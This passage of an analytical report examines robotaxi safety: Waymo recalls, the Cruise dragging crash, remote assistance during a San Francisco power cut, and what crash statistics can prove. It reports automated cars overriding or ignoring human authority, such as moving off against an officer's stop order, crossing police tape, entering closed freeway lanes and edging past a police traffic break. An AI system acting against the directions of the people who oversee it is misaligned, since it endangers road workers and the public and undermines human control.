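This kind of failure can arise if software checks ten times a second whether it can detect a person signalling "stop", and otherwise follows the ordinary rules of the junction. When a passing lorry hides the officer, the program goes back to the ordinary rules, just as it would if the officer had left.

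The obvious fix is for the car to store the order until something specific cancels it. If officers direct traffic for an hour on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one leaves while the car's view is blocked for ten seconds is about 0.3%. A car that treats a hidden officer as absent would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The officer is much more likely to have changed the signal than to have left, but the car loses only a few seconds by waiting to see it. If the view clears and nobody is there, the car can go back to obeying the lights. Without some such way to cancel the order, it would stay at the junction until somebody intervened.

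An empty-looking junction is a poor reason for a driverless car to overrule an officer, because an officer standing in the middle of the road can often see vehicles that the car can't.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, about six months after the crash. It filed recall 26E087 on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the aim as improving the cars' response to manual commands from police and other emergency staff. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

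Waymo linked only one collision to the fault. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how often a car moved off despite an order not to, without hitting anything.

### Police tape in Phoenix

Two weeks after Waymo finished the update, another of its cars set off when it should have waited. On the evening of 20 November, police in Phoenix were investigating a crash near Glendale Avenue that had seriously injured two people. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that a driverless Waymo drove through the tape around the scene and got stuck in the junction. An officer called Waymo's support staff, who guided the car out remotely.

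Waymo gave the station a different account. The car, with nobody inside, was waiting to turn right when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the rear bumper of a police SUV. The tape later came off the bumper and fell to the road in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front and signalled it to stop, and it did. After he contacted support, the car backed up and left by another route.

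The two accounts differ on whether the tape was still up when the car moved. If it was, the car drove through a barrier in plain view. If Waymo is right that the tape had fallen, the mistake was smaller, but as in the crash in May, the car moved once the visible sign of the order had gone. A human driver who had watched the officer tie the tape would probably have realised that the road was still closed after it fell. In Waymo's version, the car did at least obey a hand signal from an officer standing directly in front of it.

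### How well software reads gestures

Brooks doubted that the deep-learning networks of his time could follow an officer's pointing. In February 2019, however, Waymo released a video of one of its cars following a police officer's signals at a junction in Tempe where the traffic lights were out. In one common method, a network marks key points on a person's body, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and the system classifies how those points move over a second or two. This works best for gestures that resemble the training examples.

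Vision-language models might cope better with improvised gestures, because they can describe movements that nobody defined in advance. Tonko Bossen, Andreas Møgelmose and Ross Greer tested this in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025). They gave models video clips of people making traffic gestures such as "stop" and "reverse", some acted and some filmed in ordinary traffic. The models had no special training for the task.

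The researchers scored classification with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often a model is right when it names a gesture with what share of the instances of that gesture it finds. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, while descriptions written by human experts scored 0.70. The models' descriptions also differed a good deal in wording from the experts', with an average similarity below 0.59.

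Even the experts' descriptions scored only 0.70, so the best model reached slightly more than half of what was realistically possible. That is far too low for a car to rely on. The models date from early 2025 at the latest, and newer models or one trained on gestures may do much better.

Such tests measure whether software can read a gesture, which is only part of the task. Waymo's car read the officer's gesture correctly on 8 May. A more useful test would include several lanes, a person with no authority who also waves, and a bus that hides the officer halfway through.

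### Thirteen freeway entries in spring

Waymo had more trouble with road crews on freeways. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, pointed out at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo therefore knew of the general hazard before the first entries that led to a recall.

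Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), is the main record of what followed. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Crews had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

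A car can easily fit between the cones that close a lane. American guidance lets crews space them up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit, so at 65 mph the gaps can be 130 feet (40 metres). People mentally join the cones into a line, but a planner that treated each cone only as an object to avoid could steer the car between them.

According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding unspecified "other freeway hazards", or both. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, suggests that the cars may have used the closed road to get around backed-up traffic. Better recognition of cones would not fix a wrong priority, which resembles the fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses.

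Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that entered a closed lane in the Bay Area in May. He told CBS News, in *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, that lanes were merging confusingly and that the car then accelerated down the construction lane for roughly 20 seconds, with police in the distance. He estimated its speed at 70 mph, and at that speed a car would cover about 600 metres in 20 seconds. His estimate may be high, but freeway speeds leave much less room for a late correction than city speeds do. At 65 mph, a car needs about 60 metres to stop in an emergency and 210 metres to stop gently, nearly seven times the distances needed at 25 mph.

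Waymo suspended freeway driving again and filed the recall of 3,871 cars on 17 June. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to the filing, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

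### The traffic break

The June update included an improvement concerning emergency vehicles, but the filing describes it only for a car that detects it may be in a construction zone. On 6 November, a Waymo encountered California Highway Patrol cars on an ordinary stretch of Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where officers were running a traffic break to hold traffic back while a crew cleared debris. In a typical break, Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes, and nobody may pass.

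Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video in which the driverless car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, until an officer swerves into the gap. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol confirmed several officers used their vehicles to block the Waymo, which then stayed behind with the other traffic. Hogan's claim that the car tried to "blow right by" seems too strong if it hesitated, but it stayed back only after the officers had blocked it.

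Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he didn't need to know the rule to slow down, because he reasoned that a police car swerving ahead with its lights on probably didn't want him to speed up. William Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor, gave a similar explanation in a television interview quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), saying that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context".

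The context here included fairly plain clues, such as the patrol cars' lights, their odd movement and the row of drivers hanging back. A programmer could write a rule never to pass a patrol car that is behaving like this. Since traffic breaks are routine in California, it was reasonable to expect such a rule before the first driverless car went onto a freeway there.

### More entries, and a ban

The remaining information about the autumn comes mainly from Waymo's filing for a second recall, 26E086, as Tiền Phong reports it, and from statements by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

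| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars misread lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles | On 6 November Waymo narrowed where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars drove into construction areas marked with cones | Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |
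| 11 November | No new entry reported | The DMV banned driverless Waymos from California's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationally |
| 19 November | No new entry reported | Waymo filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 cars, with a permanent remedy still in development |

The best-known entry involved three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV dated it to 5 November, which would put those cars among the first eight rather than the later three. The eight may also include the car at the traffic break, since the description covers lanes closed by patrol vehicles.

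The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited the Burlingame entry and the traffic break. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, with evidence covering construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. A Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

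### What the repeat entries show

Twenty-four entries into closed lanes in seven months are hard to call isolated incidents. Koopman had already called the spring series Waymo's third failed quick fix, and the autumn entries strengthen his case because they show that the June remedy did not block every way into a closed lane.

They don't show that it had no effect. Waymo listed 13 entries from roughly its first six months of public freeway service and 11 from the four and a half months after its return, so the monthly average rose from about 2.1 to 2.4. But the fleet had grown. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles each month after their return, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 40%. As with the school buses, there is no count of the closures the cars passed.

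The counts are also less reliable than they look. Five of the thirteen spring entries happened on one day and seven on another, as one might expect from cars running the same software. They therefore represent only a few separate failures, and a single confusing closure could change the total a great deal. Waymo and the police were probably also watching more closely by the autumn. The same outcome can also have different causes. A car that ignores a row of cones to avoid another hazard needs a different fix from one that doesn't understand a patrol car.

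The three entries on 9 November matter most because they came three days after Waymo tried to keep its cars away from closed lanes altogether. Keeping a car out of a closure should be easier than teaching it to drive correctly around one, but Waymo's attempt failed, perhaps because it didn't know about those closures or its restriction was too narrow.

Nobody reported a collision or an injury in any of the 24 entries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* confirms this for the spring, and Waymo reported the same for the autumn. This counts in Waymo's favour, since the cars may well have been avoiding workers and equipment even in the wrong lane. But the sample is small. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 24. Workers behind cones also assume the lane is closed, so they may have their backs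 to the traffic.

Human drivers enter closed lanes too, as several did behind the Waymo in 2024. Nearly 900 people a year have died in American work zone crashes in recent years, although many of those crashes didn't involve anyone entering a closed lane. Without a rate for human drivers, the 24 entries can't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at staying out of closed lanes.

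### Telling cars about closures in advance

A car wouldn't have to interpret every cone if the road crew told its operator about the closure. Road agencies in the United States can already publish planned roadworks in a common digital format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which gives the location, times and lanes affected. A fleet operator can load this data into its maps and route cars elsewhere. Such notice might have prevented the six Phoenix entries, because crews had planned those closures.

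Someone has to send the notice, though, and it has to be right. A crew may start two hours late, close a different lane or move its cones along the road as the work advances. If 95% of closures appear in the data and a fleet passes 1,000 closures a week, its cars will still meet 50 that are not in the data. The data may also list closures that never happened, but these only cause an unnecessary detour.

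Emergencies are harder because they are unplanned. According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), California rules approved in April 2026 let local officials limit access to an area during an emergency by geofencing it, or drawing a boundary around it on a digital map. A state law passed in 2024 gives companies two minutes after receiving a geofencing message to direct their cars to leave or avoid the area. Two minutes is quick enough for a large fire, but a car at 65 mph covers about 3.5 kilometres in that time. An officer who has just seen debris in the road is also unlikely to draw a boundary on a map before responding. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the traffic break on Interstate 280.

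Equipment can send some notices automatically. Some American emergency vehicles already carry transponders that alert navigation apps when the crew switches on the lights, and manufacturers sell cones and arrow boards that transmit their own positions. Busy officers then don't have to remember to send a notice, but only where their agency has bought the devices. An alert that a patrol car has its lights on also doesn't indicate whether drivers should pass it, stop or stay behind. Anyone who could forge such messages could close a street to robotaxis, so operators have to verify the sender.

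The car should therefore avoid any road that the digital data lists as closed. A missing listing is only weak evidence that the road is open, because the crew may have put out its cones five minutes ago without reporting the closure.

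## Stopping and asking a human for help

A driverless car will sometimes meet an unreported road closure, or something much stranger. Developers' standard answer is that the car only has to detect that something is wrong, stop safely and ask a person what to do, without understanding the event itself. A new employee does much the same when they phone the manager about a problem they can't handle.

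Stopping and asking a human for help works only if the software detects its own uncertainty, the car stops where it endangers nobody, and a person replies before the delay does harm. Each of these steps has failed in San Francisco.

### What remote staff do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about the people who help their vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can give the lorries information or advice but can't drive them. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

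Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Staff do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a question, an agent answers it, then returns to a pool to wait for another. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take round an obstacle, and staff also help cars that have entered closed lanes. The car drives itself throughout and can reject the advice. Some companies allow a little remote driving. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though by February its staff had used it only in training.

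At that time Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. A signal typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. An answer takes longer because the agent has to look at the scene. In its letter to the senator, Waymo gave the average as "a matter of seconds". That is quick enough for a stationary car but too slow to help a moving car avoid a collision, which Waymo doesn't expect remote staff to do.

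None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff help its vehicles. Waymo argued that the number of requests isn't very informative, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but the senator had also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan. The staffing figures aren't enough to work out the rate of help either. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working constantly could answer one question for every three miles the fleet drove, but the true rate could be one question in hundreds of miles if they were idle most of the day.

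The companies all told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 after an agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. But the car in Austin had requested help because its software couldn't determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

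### How software detects the unfamiliar

Because nobody watches the cars continuously, a car usually gets help only if its software registers a problem. One simple way to do this is to use the confidence score that a network attaches to each label. The network first gives every label i a raw score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three labels scores a van 6 for "vehicle", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "bicycle". The formula that turns scores into probabilities makes "vehicle" 98% likely. A camel doesn't fit any of the labels well, so it scores 0, −4 and −5. "Vehicle" is still 98% likely, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The percentage measures how much better one label fits than the others, even if none fits well.

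In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, in a common type of neural network, confidence in a label can rise to nearly 100% as an input moves further from the training data.

Engineers have tried other signals. They can train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning, although networks trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake. They can also measure how far a scene lies from the training examples, using the network's internal numbers as coordinates. A third method is to train a program to estimate how probable an image is, but these estimates can be misleading. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such a program, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

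These methods detect unfamiliar appearances, so they can miss an unusual event involving familiar objects. The pickup being towed in Phoenix looked like any other pickup, and only its movement was odd. A running total of surprise could detect odd movement, but only after the event has begun.

Any detector also needs a threshold. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it will flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar scenes. Waymo's cars probably use a low threshold for asking, since they resolve most of their questions without help.

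### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street instead of waiting for help, because its software had reached a definite but wrong conclusion about what had happened. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a state regulator. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

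At 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan pointed to a possible collision, which the software did not consider |
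| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | She entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.5 metres ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.3 | The software labelled her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at nearly 19 mph and registered a side impact |
| 1.8 | It stopped, and a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while the car was still moving |
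| 5.8 | A slipping wheel triggered a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest with the woman underneath |

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the second movement. The software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's location. Koopman adds that the car's body partly hid her from its lidar. Pulling over would have been sensible if the car had only had a minor side impact, as the software had registered, because a damaged car shouldn't sit in traffic.

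Two cruder checks worked better. The car braked because something was in the road ahead, although it was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian. It later stopped because it detected that its wheels weren't moving it properly. Without that second check, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet instead of 20. Neither check depended on identifying what had happened, which gives the developers' answer some support, but both worked too late to prevent serious injury.

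If the car had stayed where it was, the remote staff might well have prevented the dragging. They were in Arizona, and one of them told a Cruise interviewer that "you could see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if this holds up traffic. He suspects that Cruise's designers had a reason to make the car move instead, because stranded Cruise cars had already drawn a lot of criticism for blocking streets.

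This is a general difficulty with the minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this kind of stop needn't be the least risky option. Reaching it can also be dangerous. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars will pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff. Pulling over is reasonable after most collisions, but only if the car can reliably rule out a person underneath.

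The people at Cruise handled their part badly too. Koopman found no sign that anyone at the company or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Remote staff had seen the woman on the bonnet within seconds, but news that the car had dragged her spread through the company only after an engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators and city officials. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the officials a full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

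### Cars in the way of emergency services

A stopped car can also do harm by blocking other people. When a driverless car is in the way at an emergency in San Francisco, firefighters may try to direct it by hand. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move it remotely either, it may release the car so that a firefighter can drive it away.

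*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, describes three cases from a power cut on 20 December 2025. Firefighters at the burning substation that caused the power cut had to move a Waymo car to let other crews in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. That evening, a Waymo also blocked a fire crew on its way to a building fire, although the city had messaged driverless-car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the area. A dispatcher who rang about that car was on hold at 5:53.

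Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services that day, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than average. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that emergency crews had to move a car themselves twice, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

The city says it can't always separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power cut. But it received 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, a day without a power cut, when the city had activated its emergency centre. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls before a text message from the mayor got Waymo to act. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way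 to a mass shooting in Austin.

A California law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would remove the long waits on hold, but it wouldn't help when remote staff can't move the car.

### The San Francisco power cut

The cars stopped that day to ask staff for help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and programmed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, but it also let the cars ask staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This precaution dated from Waymo's early days and had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests left staff with a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to congestion on already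 overwhelmed streets.

The city's filing quotes further figures that Waymo gave the state. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. They averaged nearly two long stops per car and about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have had other causes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone fetching it. Waymo's crews or tow trucks collected cars 62 times.

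Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm and told the cars to pull over. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, so suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly.

### When every car asks at once

A small example shows how a company can have plenty of staff on a normal day and far too few in a power cut. Suppose that a city has 800 robotaxis and ten agents, and each question takes an agent 30 seconds. The agents can answer 1,200 questions an hour. (All the figures are invented, since Waymo hasn't published its rates.)

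| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| How often a moving car asks | Every 2 hours | Every 20 minutes |
| Questions if every car keeps moving | 400 an hour | 2,400 an hour |
| Questions the agents can answer | 1,200 an hour | 1,200 an hour |
| Result | About 1 question in 400 has to wait | Half the cars are waiting at any moment |

On the ordinary evening, the questions arrive independently and the agents are busy only a third of the time. In the power cut, each car might meet a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one in four of them, or three times an hour. The agents can give 1,200 answers an hour, which is enough to keep only 400 cars moving. The other 400 wait about 20 minutes each.

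This problem is saturation in Woods's sense, and shared software makes it more likely. Because power cuts are rare, a yearly average of requests for help would not show it. A power cut that causes the cars to request help also leads the emergency services to call the company and leaves tow trucks stuck in the same traffic.

The company in the example could double its staff, but it would have to do so within minutes of the lights going out. At a hearing in March, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company could increase its remote staff to match demand. His colleague Sam Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many extra people Waymo had hired.

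Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to human agents. It updated the fleet so that cars receive information about a power cut and can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, if cars asked for help at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in four, they would send at most 480 questions an hour, which ten agents could easily answer.

The remedy makes sense, but more cars will cross without confirmation from staff, and an error in the shared software could recur at every dark junction. Waymo told the supervisors that the 7,000 crossings had passed without incident, which suggests that the cars can manage dark signals fairly well, though staff had confirmed some of those crossings. The update also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests for help. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, burst water mains and crowds in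 the road. The phone network might also fail, and then no requests would get through, however many staff were available.

### How much judgement the cars borrow

Stopping and asking for help can replace some of a human driver's intuition. A car that brakes for an unidentified object, or stops because its wheels are slipping, can limit the harm without knowing what is happening. On a quiet street, a ten-second wait for advice about a fallen branch doesn't matter much. Many of the events that critics say require intuition are similarly slow, including Brooks's closed street in Cambridge.

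When a car gets advice about an unforeseen event, the intuition comes from the remote human agent. She glances at the camera images, recognises a street party or a burst pipe, and suggests a way round. She may be as experienced as any driver, but she has only seconds to look, hasn't seen what led up to the situation, and may be thousands of miles away. Dozens of vehicles share this human judgement instead of each having a driver, which works as long as few of them need help at once.

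A car has to detect by itself that it needs human help. A taxi passenger may shout when the driver misses something, but remote staff see nothing until the car contacts them. The car also has to react to fast events without help, and its designers have to decide in advance whether it should stay still or move while it waits for help.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real issue is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe in combination. That seems right, and it applies to the companies' successes as well as their failures. If a robotaxi has a good safety record, remote assistants in Arizona or the Philippines may deserve part of the credit. It is impossible to estimate how much while the companies withhold how often a remote assistant's answer changed what a car did.

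## What miles driven can prove about rare events

A fleet's crash record is much better evidence about common harms than rare ones, because it contains only the events that have had time to happen. For common harms, it supports an argument developers often make to their critics: if driverless cars crash much less than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody can list the situations they will face. The record covers every event the cars have met, foreseen or not, and includes the benefit of any help from remote staff.

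### No deaths in n miles

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. Its true death rate, λ deaths per mile, may still be above zero. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is 3/n per mile, because a fleet with a higher rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of such a record. After 10 million miles without a death, the limit is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the American average. Tesla has claimed about 10 million miles, though perhaps not all of them were driverless.

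*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, all of which the fleet must drive without a death. This is the minimum, and the report's other questions require far more driving.

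| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no such events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

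The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from how much random counts vary. A count of x deaths has a margin of error of about 1.96√x, which is 20% of x when x is 96. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles. The calculation in the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. A fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles for an exact version of the same test to detect the difference, and a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would need about 580 million.

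Kalra and Paddock concluded in 2016 that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode since 2009. The conclusion still holds, although fleets now drive much further. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, but it does so by running a public service, so it gathers the evidence about deaths after the public has taken the risk.

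### Waymo's figures

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in this table are calculated from its published percentages.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes, against the number expected |
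|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3, against 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80, against 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183, against 1,024 |

Waymo's count of three is small, but it is too far below 58 for luck to explain the difference. Allowing for chance in that count, the reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%, provided the human figure is right.

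When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the number of crashes in the smaller group, which is Waymo's. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human group has driven more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly changes the margin of error. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) makes a common mistake when it objects that the comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

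Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74% instead of 82%.

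San Francisco affects the total more than its share of miles would suggest. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar everywhere, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Leaving out the Bay Area reduces the overall improvement to about 73%.

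Waymo employees have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers. An early paper reported 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later one covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Peer reviewers can check a method, but they don't usually collect the data again.

### Objections to the comparison

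Average human driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, often in old cars. Infobae reports an objection that comparing driverless cars with this average mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking in a modern vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that tests part of this objection. The study covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of drivers in recent cars with driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, almost the same as its advantage over all drivers (88% and 92%).

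Modern equipment therefore explains little of the difference. The study doesn't isolate sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo argues, correctly, that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Without that figure, the record can't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman also objects that insurance and risk management are not the same as safety. Insurance claims cover only what somebody asked an insurer to pay for, so a blocked ambulance may never appear in them.

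Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect from 167 driverless crashes. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of police-reported crashes between human drivers. The share was 44% among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

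Jang's figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. They come from a single-author preprint with a small sample, and trips with passengers may follow different routes from empty trips. Waymo also has a good reply. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made the most useful independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports on driverless and test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property or with a human driving, and trivial events such as a parking gate hitting a car.

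For the remaining 736, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the price of the sensors. They judged that 22% would probably or possibly have reached the police. The distinction matters because companies report scrapes that most drivers would forget. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. On this evidence, the caution that Cummings suspected of causing rear-end crashes had not made them more frequent per mile, though they make up a large share of the remaining crashes.

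The results vary a good deal by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS used human crashes from the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to busier districts, where people crash more. This difference in benchmarks probably explains part of the gap.

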